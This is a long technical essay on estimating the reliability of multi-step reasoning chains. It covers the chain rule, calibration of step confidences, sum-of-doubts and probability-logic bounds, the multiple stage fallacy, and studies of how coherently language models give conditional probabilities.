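q_k − p_k = ρ_k × √(p_k(1 − p_k)) × √((1 − R_{k−1}) / R_{k−1}).

To derive this, let S be the event that all earlier steps are right, which has probability R_{k−1}. The covariance between step k and S is q_k R_{k−1} − p_k R_{k−1}, and dividing by R_{k−1} gives q_k − p_k. Writing the covariance as the correlation times the two standard deviations gives the formula. If every ρ_k is zero or positive, the marginal product can't be higher than the chain reliability.

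The last factor in the formula weakens the bound over long chains. It is 0.33 when the chance of reaching a step without an error is 0.9, 1 when that chance is 0.5, and 3 when it is 0.1. For ten steps at 0.95 that are close to independent, the whole bound roughly equals the correlation, so a correlation of 0.05 at every step puts chain reliability within about 0.05 of 0.60. Lin and colleagues calculate that the bound for twenty steps at 0.9 is about eight times the correlation. It exceeds 1 once the correlation reaches about 0.13, and is then uninformative because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

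Much of this looseness comes from the factors that the bound drops. At step 20, the last two factors of the formula multiply to 0.76. The exact difference also multiplies this by the chance of getting through 19 steps without an error, which is 0.135. The exact formula therefore stays informative for long chains, but using it requires knowing the sign and size of every term.

Those terms have to be estimated from graded chains, and few long chains stay free of errors. In the twenty-step example, only about 135 of 1,000 chains provide evidence about the last conditional probability. Anyone who has graded all those steps can also count the chains with no errors. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest that someone with enough labels may do better by fitting a forecast of the whole run directly. Their proposition is mainly useful for explaining why a marginal product went wrong.

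### The confidence product is a different number

The marginal product is a single number for a whole population of chains. The owner instead computes the confidence product by multiplying the confidences her model gave for one chain. Even if a step's confidence is calibrated, it matches the marginal probability only on average.

Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. On easy problems both steps are certain to be right. On hard ones each step has an even chance, independently of the other. The model can tell the two kinds apart and states the right confidence for each:

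| Problem | Share | Step 1 | Step 2 | Confidence product | Chain reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All (average) | 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The confidence product is correct for every problem. The marginal product is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. This is below the average reliability of 0.625 and doesn't match the reliability of either kind of problem.

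The two outcomes are independent within each kind of problem, but across all problems they have a correlation of 1/3, because a correct first step suggests that the problem is easy. An auditor who finds correlated errors across a mixed set of problems has therefore shown that the marginal product is wrong, but not that the confidence product is wrong.

The same thing can happen with the owner's numbers. Suppose all ten steps are certain to be correct in half the chains, while in the other half each step independently has a 0.9 chance of being correct. Every step has a marginal probability of 0.95, so the marginal product is 0.60. The average chain reliability is 0.67, because the easy chains have a reliability of 1.00 and the hard ones 0.35. A model that distinguishes the two kinds will state 1.00 for each step of an easy chain and 0.90 for each step of a hard one, and both products will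 be right. A model that always states 0.95 is also calibrated at every step, but its product is 0.60 for every chain. If the owner should sign a contract only when the product is 0.9 or above, she would refuse all of them, including the half that are certain to be sound.

Lin and colleagues split the difference between the confidence product and chain reliability into two parts:

confidence product − R = (confidence product − marginal product) − (R − marginal product).

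Proposition 2 bounds only the part in the second bracket. The total can be misleading for a single chain because R is an average over all problems. For an easy problem in the table, the difference is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, even though the product is exactly right for that problem. The average difference over all problems is more informative, and in this example it is zero.

They also derive a bound on the average difference. This bound is the one from Proposition 2 plus a similar term for correlation among the confidences. In the example, each term is 0.083, so the bound is 0.167, while the true average difference is zero. The two effects cancel because the confidences rise and fall together in the same way as the outcomes, but the bound adds them.

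Even an average difference of zero would not make the product calibrated, since products that are too high could offset products that are too low. Lin and colleagues leave bounding the product's calibration error directly as an open problem. They suggest that it would require calibration for each combination of confidence and position in the chain.

### When the confidence product is calibrated

A stronger condition guarantees that the product is calibrated. The condition is that, among chains that have the same complete list of confidences, v_1 to v_T, and were right at every step before t, a fraction v_t are right at step t. This has to hold for every list and every step.

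The proof applies the chain rule within each list of confidences. Among chains with confidences v_1 to v_T, the conditional step probabilities are v_1, v_2 and so on, so a fraction v_1 × … × v_T of the chains are right at every step. (If one of the confidences is zero, no chain with that list is right at every step, and the product is also zero.) Different lists can have the same product, as with 0.9 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.9, which both equal 0.72. If 72 percent of the chains with each such list are right at every step, so are 72 percent of all these chains combined. Therefore, among chains with a confidence product of r, a fraction r are right at every step, which is what calibration means.

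Each confidence has to take the earlier steps into account, but the steps don't have to be independent. Suppose that exactly one of the two steps is right on each hard problem in the table. The stated 0.5 is still calibrated for each step, but the second step always fails when the first is right. Its confidence given a correct first step should therefore be 0, and the product of 0.25 is too high. If the two steps are instead always right or wrong together, that confidence should be 1, and 0.25 is too low.

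The words "complete list" also matter because the list includes confidences stated later. Suppose a model always gives step 1 a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time. It then gives step 2 a confidence of 0.8 if step 1 was correct and 0.6 if it was wrong, and those are the true success rates of step 2 in each case. Each confidence is correct given everything that came before it. But when the confidences are 0.5 and 0.8, every step is correct 80 percent of the time, while the product is 0.40. When they are 0.5 and 0.6, the first step is always wrong, so the chain is never fully correct, while the product is 0.30.

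The error comes from the first confidence, which became outdated once the model had more information. If the model revised it to 1 or 0, the product would be 0.8 or 0, respectively, and correct in both cases. The owner could ask for all ten confidences again after the chain is finished, so that the early ones can reflect information from later steps.

Small violations of the condition cause limited error. If each of the T confidences differs from the right conditional probability by at most ε, the product is wrong by at most T × ε, by the argument used for the bound in Proposition 2. For ten steps and an ε of 0.02, that limit is 0.20. If all ten confidences are 0.95 and the true values are all 0.97, the actual error is about 0.14.

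The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A model might assign two steps confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 when the right values are 0.75 and 0.6. Both pairs multiply to 0.45, so the product is correct although neither confidence is. The product can therefore test well on finished chains even if the step confidences are wrong, and that result may not hold for chains of a different length.

### A lower bound from floors

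The owner may be satisfied with a figure that chain reliability can't fall below. Call any sequence of correct steps up to some point a correct prefix, and count the problem itself as part of it. Suppose that after every correct prefix, step t is right with probability at least f_t, the floor for that step. Then

R ≥ f_1 × f_2 × … × f_T.

This holds because q_t is the average success probability of step t over all correct prefixes. Every value in the average is at least f_t, so q_t is too. Replacing each q_t in the chain rule with f_t therefore cannot raise the product. The steps can again depend on one another in any way, as long as the success probability of each step t is at least its floor f_t after every correct prefix.

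Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, use this argument for a model whose steps pass through a checker. The model proposes a version of the step, and the checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection the model tries again from the same point, up to K times, and the whole run stops if the checker rejects every attempt. Suppose that after any correct prefix, the checker rejects an attempt with probability at most ρ, and at most a share α of the versions it accepts are wrong. Each step then has a floor of (1 − ρᴷ)(1 − α), and for N steps

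R ≥ [(1 − ρᴷ)(1 − α)]ᴺ.

Here ρ is a rejection rate, not a correlation. Their example has 100 steps, up to 12 attempts per step, a rejection rate of one half and an error rate of 0.0002 among accepted versions, which gives a bound just above 0.956.

More attempts make it less likely that a run gets stuck, but they don't make an accepted step more likely to be correct. If 5 percent of accepted versions are wrong, the bound for ten steps stays below 0.599 however many attempts the model gets. To guarantee a chain reliability of 0.95, the error rate among accepted versions must be below about 0.5 percent. With an error rate of 0.2 percent and a rejection rate of one half, nine attempts per step are enough.

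#### Why calibration does not supply a floor

An accuracy measured on separate problems may not hold inside a chain. Liu and colleagues warn that a bound averaged over standalone inputs can fail for inputs produced by earlier stages of a chain. They tested four DeepSeek models on pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. Average success on the second problem was 36.2 percent when the prompt contained nothing from the first, and 57.2 percent when it contained the first problem's answer. The instructions in the prompts also differed, so the answer itself may not have caused the increase, but success on the same problem still changed with the rest of the prompt. Success rose in this case, but a bound must also hold when the added material lowers it.

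Ordinary calibration has a similar limitation because it averages over all chains, including those that have already gone wrong. In the ten-step chains whose errors never coincide, a confidence of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated at every step. But after nine correct steps, the tenth is right only 91 percent of the time. Treating 0.95 as a floor for each step gives a supposed lower bound of 0.599, which is higher than the actual chain reliability of 0.50.

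Calibration among chains with no earlier error is better, because it concerns the conditional probabilities in the chain rule. But these probabilities are still averages over different prefixes. In the mix of easy and hard ten-step chains, every average conditional step probability is at least 0.95, and the average chain reliability of 0.67 is above 0.95^10, or about 0.599. A hard chain's reliability is only 0.35, so a lower bound that holds for every chain in the mix has to use 0.9 per step.

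Such floors are also very hard to learn from data alone. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies methods that use graded cases to give an interval for the success probability of each new case. The intervals must contain the true probability at least, say, 95 percent of the time, whatever the population looks like. Barber proves that if no two cases are exactly alike, these intervals have a minimum average width that does not shrink as the sample grows.

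Suppose every case has a true success probability of 0.95. Barber's formula then gives an average interval width of at least 0.5 at the 95 percent level. A floor is the lower end of an interval that runs up to 1, so floors from such a method can't average more than 0.5. Ten floors of 0.5 multiply to about 0.001.

Because each case appears only once, the recorded outcomes look the same whether every case has a 0.95 chance of success or 95 percent of cases are certain to succeed and the other 5 percent are certain to fail. This doesn't affect calibration, which concerns only the overall success rate among cases with the same confidence, and that rate is 95 percent in both populations. But a floor on the chance of success has to hold for every case, including those that are certain to fail.

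Long written prefixes almost never repeat, so setting a useful lower bound on the success rate after each one requires an assumption or some knowledge of how the steps are produced. The owner might know an upper bound on a checker's error rate, or be willing to assume that similar prefixes have similar success rates. Otherwise, she can take chains like hers, grade the steps whose earlier steps were all correct, and estimate a lower bound for each average q_t. If all ten bounds hold, their product is a valid lower bound on the average reliability of such chains, though her own chain may be harder than average.

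## Whether people and models supply the right conditional probabilities

The chain rule needs conditional step probabilities. To give the owner a conditional probability for step 6, a person or a model has to judge that step as if someone had confirmed steps 1 to 5. People have argued for a decade about how well anyone can do this, and researchers have recently begun to test language models on it.

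### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6 percent. By March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. His chance of passing the other two was 25 percent by Silver's numbers but 74 percent on prediction markets, where people bet on events.

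Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, used this case in 2016 to describe what he calls the multiple stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages that lead to an outcome, assigns a probability to each, multiplies them and gets a small number. He mainly objects that people multiply absolute probabilities instead of conditional ones. Silver was probably picturing the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than a Trump who had already been winning for months. Yudkowsky adds that knowing about this mistake may not be enough to avoid it, because people change their minds less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. He also says people ignore alternative routes to the outcome, although he doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.

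Another criticism is that people tend to give middling probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. If a conclusion that needs ten steps has a true probability of 0.90, the ten conditional probabilities have to average about 0.99. A cautious person who never goes above 0.95 can't get a product above 0.60, and one who never goes above 0.90 can't get a product above 0.35. The owner's ten identical values of 0.95 could have come from this kind of caution.

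The Trump case is weaker evidence than it looks. Yudkowsky allows that a low initial probability might have been reasonable. If the last two stages had a 74 percent chance, a total of 2 percent requires the first four to average about 0.41 each, which is not absurd for a candidate who surprised so many people. The market price also reflected how Trump had actually passed those four stages, whereas the chain rule needs an average over all the ways he might have passed them, including narrow wins after which his chances would have been worse.

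#### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that his probabilities had already been conditional. Each was the chance that one thing would go wrong if everything earlier on the list had gone right.

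His explanation also shows how easy it is to mistakenly word a conditional probability as a joint one. He described one of these numbers as the chance that society doesn't collapse but his cryonics organization fails anyway. If society has a 20 percent chance of collapsing, and the organization has a 10 percent chance of failing if society doesn't collapse, the conditional probability is 0.10 and the joint probability is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08.

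Kaufman accepted that imagined successes are hard to update on and called this a real downside of the method. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained the difficulty by noting that Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3 percent chance that his freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, the likely reason would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would also improve the chances of revival.

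Some invented numbers show how large this update can be. Suppose cryonics has a 10 percent chance of becoming a big industry. If it does, preservation has a 25 percent chance of going well and revival technology has a 50 percent chance of arriving. If it doesn't, those chances are 0.5 and 5 percent. Overall, the chance of good preservation is then about 3 percent, and the chance of revival technology is 9.5 percent. But if preservation goes well, the chance of revival technology is 43 percent. Someone who imagined successful preservation without asking what had caused it might stay near 9.5 percent.

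The chain rule holds even when people or models supply the wrong conditional probabilities. Some defenders of staged estimates joke about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. If every stage is necessary and the product is too low, at least one of the conditional probabilities must be too low, and a critic should be able to identify it.

Kaufman also defends the method by pointing to conversion funnels. A shop might multiply the share of visitors who look at a product, the share of those who put it in their basket, and the share of those who then pay. He says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. But the shop's numbers are conditional because it counts each share among people who reached that stage, whereas Kaufman had to imagine his. Another comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting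 tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used staged estimates all the time. Neither side has compared a large set of such estimates with actual outcomes.

### Correlated estimates and dependent events

A related argument uses Joseph Carlsmith's report on the risk of AI takeover, which splits the risk into six stages, including whether advanced AI becomes feasible by 2070, whether it is hard to align with human intentions, and whether it takes over. Several reviewers gave their own conditional probabilities for the stages. Reviewers who gave a high probability to one stage tended to give high probabilities to the others, with a positive correlation across reviewers for 13 of the 15 pairs of stages.

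On this argument, the pattern suggests that people underestimate how much the stages depend on each other. A general assumption, such as the idea that technology advances in sudden jumps, can affect a reviewer's view of several stages. When she imagines one stage turning out differently than she expected, she may change her view of that stage but keep the assumption.

This is a weak statistical test because the 15 correlations all come from the same six sets of estimates and so are not independent. One generally pessimistic reviewer can raise many of them at once. Fifteen fair coins would land heads 13 or more times only 0.4 percent of the time, but that figure assumes independent tosses.

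A deeper problem is that correlation between reviewers' estimates doesn't measure dependence between events. Suppose one reviewer gives every stage 0.4 and another gives every stage 0.8. Their estimates are perfectly correlated for every pair of stages, even if both reviewers believe the stages are independent. If all the reviewers had given the same numbers, there would be no correlation, however strongly the events depended on each other. The reviewers were also already giving conditional probabilities, so a high number for a late stage might come from correctly updating on the earlier ones.

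The disagreement does matter to someone who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. If she thinks each is equally likely to be right, she should multiply each reviewer's numbers first and then average the two products, which gives 0.133 for six stages. Averaging the reviewers to 0.6 per stage and then multiplying gives 0.047, which is too low because each stage that comes true is evidence for the second reviewer. After five such stages, that reviewer is 32 times as likely to be right as the first, and the chance of the sixth has risen from 0.6 to 0.79. The correlations in the Carlsmith reviews are therefore a good reason to multiply before averaging, but they are not evidence that any one reviewer's conditional probabilities are too low.

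### Confidence in a step and in the chain so far

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, directly asked four open-weight models of 7 to 15 billion parameters for two confidence ratings as they solved school and competition mathematics problems. After each step, the models stated a "step confidence" that this step "taken on its own" was correct, and an "on-track" confidence that all steps so far were correct.

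The models produced 15,200 solutions. Theron kept the correctly formatted solutions to problems that a model solved between 15 and 85 percent of the time, and had Claude Opus 5.5 find the first wrong step in each. The grader didn't see the confidences. In a separate test on solutions with known errors, it found the exact step in 85 of 100, and it agreed with Theron's own blind check in 28 of 30 cases. It located errors in 2,017 solutions:

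| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with an error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Step confidence at the first error | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| On-track confidence at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average on-track confidence in error-free solutions | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| On-track confidence minus product of step confidences, in points | +9.2 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
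| AUROC of on-track confidence among steps at the same position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

At the first error, the claim that all steps so far are correct becomes false. A perfect judge's confidence in it would drop to zero, but the models' on-track confidence was almost the same as in error-free solutions. It fell by 10 points or more at 8.7 percent of Llama's errors and at less than 2 percent of the other models' errors, not counting errors in the first step. The AUROC values are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The step number alone gave an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74, because a solution is more likely to contain an error the further it goes.

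The models' confidence in the whole chain exceeded the product of their step confidences, which Theron interprets as a failure to accumulate doubt from step to step. That interpretation holds if each step confidence is conditional on the earlier steps being correct, but the prompt asked about each step on its own. If the confidences are marginal instead, a chain can be as reliable as its weakest step, so a model could coherently give 95 percent for every step and 95 percent for the chain. The result therefore shows that the models didn't multiply their step confidences, but it doesn't establish that they should have.

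Multiplying the step probabilities would not have corrected the overconfidence either. At the first error, the average product was about 86 percent for Qwen and 95 to 99 percent for the others, but only 36 to 60 percent of the graded solutions, depending on the model, were free of errors. The models would look better on ordinary problems, since Theron kept only problems that each model sometimes failed.

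In a second experiment, Theron replaced the two confidences at the first error and let the model continue. All four models reached the right answer more often after "10%" than after "95%", by 3.7 points for Mistral and up to 22.5 points for Phi-4. But the same expression of doubt after a correct step lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 18.1 points. A stated confidence becomes part of the text the model continues from, so it can change the success rate of the steps that follow. The owner can measure her chain without altering it by asking for the confidences in a separate session after the chain is finished.

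These results are a poor guide to current models. All four models date from 2024, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. Theron warns against extending the findings to much larger models or to reasoning models. The study also didn't test whether the models would have judged their steps better in a fresh session, or whether their token probabilities reflected errors that their stated numbers did not.

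### Testing the product rule

Newer models rarely make the crudest mistake, which is to give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. In English-language tests of five models, *OptimismBench* (2026) found this in 0 to 10 percent of cases. The product rule is stricter, because it also determines how far below A the joint probability should be:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

An evaluator can test this without knowing the outcome by asking for the three probabilities in separate sessions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to forecasts of real events. A model failed if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 110 percent. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 41 percent of the tests on questions from forecasting sites and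 66 percent on questions made from news articles. Models with larger inconsistencies tended to make worse forecasts, with a correlation of up to 0.92.

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) tested the multiplication rule on questions that need two facts. They compared a Qwen reasoning model's confidence in its answer to the whole question with the product of its confidence in the first fact and its confidence in the second when the first was supplied. The average gap was 0.257 when they measured confidence by agreement among 16 samples and 0.268 when they used the probability of "True". The gap was only 0.060 for stated confidence, but this is weak evidence that the model follows the rule, because nearly all the stated numbers were close to 1, and so were their products.

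Some of the larger gaps may not reflect incoherence. Suppose a model is asked where a film's director was born. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two people being the director, and a probability of 1 to each having been born in Canada. Its confidence in "Canada" should be 1, but multiplying its confidence in the right director by its confidence in that person's birthplace gives 0.5. The product is lower because it leaves out the other possible director, who leads to the same answer. A clean test has to ask for the probability that both the director and the birthplace are right, not just the birthplace.

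#### Results for recent models

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) avoided this problem by using claims that are true only if all their parts are true. The claims concerned invented people and organizations, and the model had to judge them from reports by sources of varying reliability. One claim includes the statement that a certain publisher publishes a certain author. Given the reports, that statement has a probability of 0.487, and if it is true, the whole claim has a probability of 0.939. The correct probability for the whole claim is the product of the two, about 0.46.

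Potash asked seven recent models for such numbers in separate sessions and compared each direct answer with the one implied by its parts. The table shows the average gap in log-odds. Near a probability of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points, and a gap of 0.8 separates 0.50 from 0.69.

| Model | Reliability given in numbers | Reliability described in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.01 | 0.16 |
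| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

Half of these comparisons test the product rule, and the other half test a related rule that averages over whether a source is careful or careless. The best models come close to satisfying both rules when the problem supplies the numbers. All seven models do worse when they have to turn words like "usually" into probabilities, which is closer to what the owner's model does when it judges a contract.

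A fixed correction wouldn't help much, because the errors vary from item to item and tend in different directions for different models. On these claims, Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its parts implied, while Gemini's tended to be lower. Longer reasoning on the same question made no measurable difference. Breaking a question into conditional parts doesn't guarantee a better number, even with a recent model. Across all the kinds of problem Potash used, the answer built from parts was closer to the truth than the direct answer in only 39 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the model.

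Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, likewise found that models update correctly when they can calculate. Without extended reasoning, models generally broke Bayes' rule, which gives the correct conditional probability after new evidence. Modern reasoning models got exact results in artificial problems with known likelihoods, which written arguments seldom provide, and could approximate the answers to harder problems by running code.

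The choice and wording of questions also affect how coherent a model's probabilities are. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future stock returns and measured how far their forecasts had to move to fit any single probability distribution. The average distance ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least coherent. Even the most coherent model became less coherent when they added questions about two stocks at once, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase its incoherence tenfold.

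Adjusting probabilities afterward can make them coherent without making them much more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) studied a GPT-5.1 forecaster that broke rules simpler than the product rule, such as the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to 1. Moving its forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 percent. A second model that also read the forecaster's reasoning removed 82 to 90 percent of the inconsistency and improved the score by 9.3 percent. The paper didn't test the product rule itself.

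### Asking for a conditional probability

The owner can adapt wording that Potash used. Each conditional question began "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check, the following". For step 6 of her chain, she could write:

"Suppose a completely reliable check has confirmed that steps 1 to 5 are true exactly as written. What is the probability that step 6 is true?"

Mentioning a check tells the model not to lower its probability for step 6 because of uncertainty about the earlier steps. Asking how likely it is that "steps 1 to 5 hold and step 6 is true" would be a mistake, because that is a joint probability, which already includes that uncertainty. Potash tried only one way of stating the condition, so the study does not show whether that wording works better than a plain "assume".

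To help with imagined success, she can first ask what would best explain why all five steps were right, and whether that explanation makes step 6 more or less likely. Kaufman similarly reasoned that a world able to scan and simulate brains would probably have cheap computers, so he gave a low probability to failure from the cost of running a simulated brain.

Several signs suggest that the answers are not proper conditional probabilities:

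- The probability of step 6 stays the same with and without the condition, although an obvious common cause links it to the earlier steps.
- The order matters. If A has 0.90 and B given A has 0.80, the product is 0.72. If the model also gives B 0.85 and A given B 0.95, the product is 0.81, but both should equal the probability of A and B together.
- The direct answer for "both steps are true" is far from the product. In Potash's tests, answers with a gap above 0.5 in log-odds, such as 0.50 against 0.63, had two to five times the error of answers with a gap of 0.1 or less.
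- Splitting a step changes the total. A step at 0.90 that becomes two steps at 0.90 each now contributes only 0.81.
- Confidence in a step barely moves after someone plants an error in it.

A model that assigns a probability of 1 to everything passes all of these tests but the last, unless a common cause should have changed its answer. A model's probabilities can also be perfectly coherent but badly wrong, so the owner still has to test its answers on graded chains.

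## Lower bounds that need no independence

The product of floors gives a lower bound only if the owner knows a minimum success rate for each step that holds after every correct prefix, and she rarely does. If she knows only how often each of her ten steps is right, she can still find a lower bound on the chain's reliability.

### The range that marginal probabilities allow

Let d_t be the doubt about step t. Over many chains, the average number of wrong steps per chain is d_1 + … + d_T. Every chain with an error has at least one wrong step, so the share of chains with an error can't exceed this average:

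P(at least one step is wrong) ≤ d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T.

This is Boole's inequality, named after the logician George Boole. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the sum-of-doubts bound on chain reliability R:

R ≥ 1 − (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_T).

The argument relies only on counting errors, so it holds however the errors are related. If the doubts add up to more than 1, the bound is negative and zero replaces it. R also can't exceed the lowest of the steps' probabilities, because all the steps can be right only when the least likely one is.

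Edgington's *The Logic of Uncertainty* (1995) illustrates both limits with two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. The lengths stand for the probabilities of two claims, and the overlap stands for the probability that both are true. The matches' total length is 1.7, so they overlap by at least 0.7, and they can't overlap by more than 0.8.

For steps at 0.95, the limits are:

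| Steps | Sum-of-doubts bound | Marginal product | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

A lottery with 20 tickets and one winner shows why no better lower bound exists. Let step t be the claim that ticket t loses. Each claim has a probability of 0.95, but all twenty can't be true, because one ticket wins. The first ten are all true with probability 0.50. A formula that uses only the marginal probabilities gives the same bound for every chain with these probabilities, so a bound above 0.50 for ten steps, or above 0 for twenty, would be false for this lottery. If the steps are instead all right or all wrong together, R is 0.95, and mixtures of the two cases produce every value in between.

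Knowing how often neighboring steps are both wrong can narrow the range. In the 400 graded two-step chains from the first section, both steps were wrong in 12, or 3 percent. Suppose the same is true of each of the nine neighboring pairs in the owner's chain. The number of wrong steps minus the number of neighboring pairs that are both wrong equals the number of separate runs of errors, which is at least 1 in any chain with an error. The average number of runs is 0.50 − 9 × 0.03 = 0.23, so the probability of any error is at most 0.23 and R is at least 0.77.

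#### Marginal or conditional doubts

An unexplained 0.95 on a step may be a marginal or a conditional probability, but the sum-of-doubts bound holds either way. Every chain with an error has exactly one first error. The chance that it falls at step t is at most the marginal doubt about step t, because step t has to be wrong. It is also at most the conditional doubt, because it equals that doubt times the chance of reaching step t without an error. The owner can therefore add up the doubts even if some are marginal and others conditional.

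If she knows that some of the confidences are conditional, multiplying by them gives a higher bound. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, give an example with three facts, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, and a conclusion with a probability of 0.80 if all three are true. The probability that all three are true is at least 0.65, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.80 × 0.65 = 0.52. Subtracting all four doubts from 1 would give only 0.45. For the owner's chain, five marginal confidences followed by five conditional ones give a bound of 0.75 × 0.95⁵ = 0.58.

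Wallmann and Kleiter use "degradation" to mean that the range widens as the number of premises grows. Each new marginal premise that is less than certain reduces the lower bound until it reaches zero.

### Valid arguments with uncertain premises

Probability logic applies the same bound to valid arguments, whose conclusions can't be false when all their premises are true. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, where uncertainty means one minus probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this theorem to Patrick Suppes in 1966, and it is central to the probability logic of the philosopher Ernest Adams. It follows from Boole's inequality, which limits the chance that at least one premise is false, because the conclusion can be false only in that case. If two premises each have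 probability 0.99, the conclusion therefore has probability at least 0.98.

The guarantee holds only for valid arguments. In one of Edgington's examples, Mary has a 90 percent chance of getting a higher mark than John in a test, and John has an 80 percent chance of getting a higher mark than Sue, so Mary has at least a 70 percent chance of getting a higher mark than Sue. If the numbers are instead the chances that Mary beats John at tennis and that John beats Sue, nothing follows about a match between Mary and Sue, because Mary could beat John and still lose to someone he beats.

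#### Essential and redundant premises

*On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (Adams and Levine, 1975) shows when a conclusion can be as uncertain as the theorem allows. It calls a premise essential if the conclusion no longer follows without it. If the premises are consistent and all of them are essential, some pattern of dependence makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or to 1 if the sum is larger. With 20 such premises, each with an uncertainty of 0.05, the sum is 1, so the conclusion's probability can be 0.

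Redundant premises can help a great deal. Suppose a conclusion is true whenever more than a of n premises are true, and each premise has an uncertainty of ε. The conclusion can be false only if at least n − a premises are false. On average nε are false, so that can happen in at most a share nε / (n − a) of cases. Adams and Levine prove that this limit, which they write as

ε / (1 − a/n),

is the best possible one as long as it is below 1. If any two of three premises are enough, the limit is 1.5ε. For ε = 0.1 that is 0.15, compared with 0.028 if the errors are independent.

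Their larger example is a telephone survey of 1,000 people, each reported to be a Democrat, with an uncertainty of 0.02 for each report. The guaranteed lower bound on the probability that all 1,000 are Democrats is zero. But the conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats has an uncertainty of at most 0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however the errors depend on each other.

The owner could benefit in the same way if her ten claims were separate pieces of evidence and any six were enough for the conclusion, which would then have a probability of at least 0.90. If the conclusion needs all ten, its guaranteed minimum probability is only 0.50.

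Some premises matter more than others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an argument concludes "p, and either q or r" from the premises p, q, r and s, whose uncertainties are 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, for a total of 9/11. The argument doesn't need s, and it needs only one of q and r. A refined theorem accounts for this by multiplying each premise's uncertainty by a weight before adding them up. The weight is one divided by the size of the smallest group of premises that contains the premise and whose removal breaks the argument, counting only groups with no unnecessary members. A premise that belongs to no such group has weight 0. The weights here are 1 for p, 1/2 each for q and r, and 0 for s, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 3/11.

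Even with redundancy, the bound can be far more pessimistic than common sense. Suppose an investigator compares ten company names in pairs and finds each time that they belong to the same company, with a doubt of 0.1 about each of the 45 results. The doubts add up to 4.5, but Adams and Levine's formula uses the redundancy to limit the uncertainty that all ten names belong to one company to 0.5. If errors are independent and every grouping was equally likely at the start, the uncertainty is no more than about 0.02, even when each comparison is right only two times in three. Adams and Levine call such inferences "deceptively deductive", because most of the confidence comes from an assumption about how errors arise rather than from logic.

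The owner's chain has the lowest possible reliability, 0.50, only if an error at any one step guarantees that the other nine are right. She may have good reason to rule out such extreme dependence.

### Positive dependence

Suppose each step is at least as likely to be right after a run of correct steps as it is overall, so that q_t ≥ p_t for every step. The chain rule then gives

R = q_1 × q_2 × … × q_T ≥ p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T.

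Under this condition, the marginal product is itself a lower bound, and the owner can raise hers from 0.50 to 0.60.

One justification for the condition is that the steps share a common cause, such as the problem's difficulty. If harder problems make every step less reliable, and the steps are independent among problems of the same difficulty, the condition holds because a run of correct steps suggests an easy problem. Another is that mistakes tend to cause more mistakes, as when a wrong total carries over into the next calculation.

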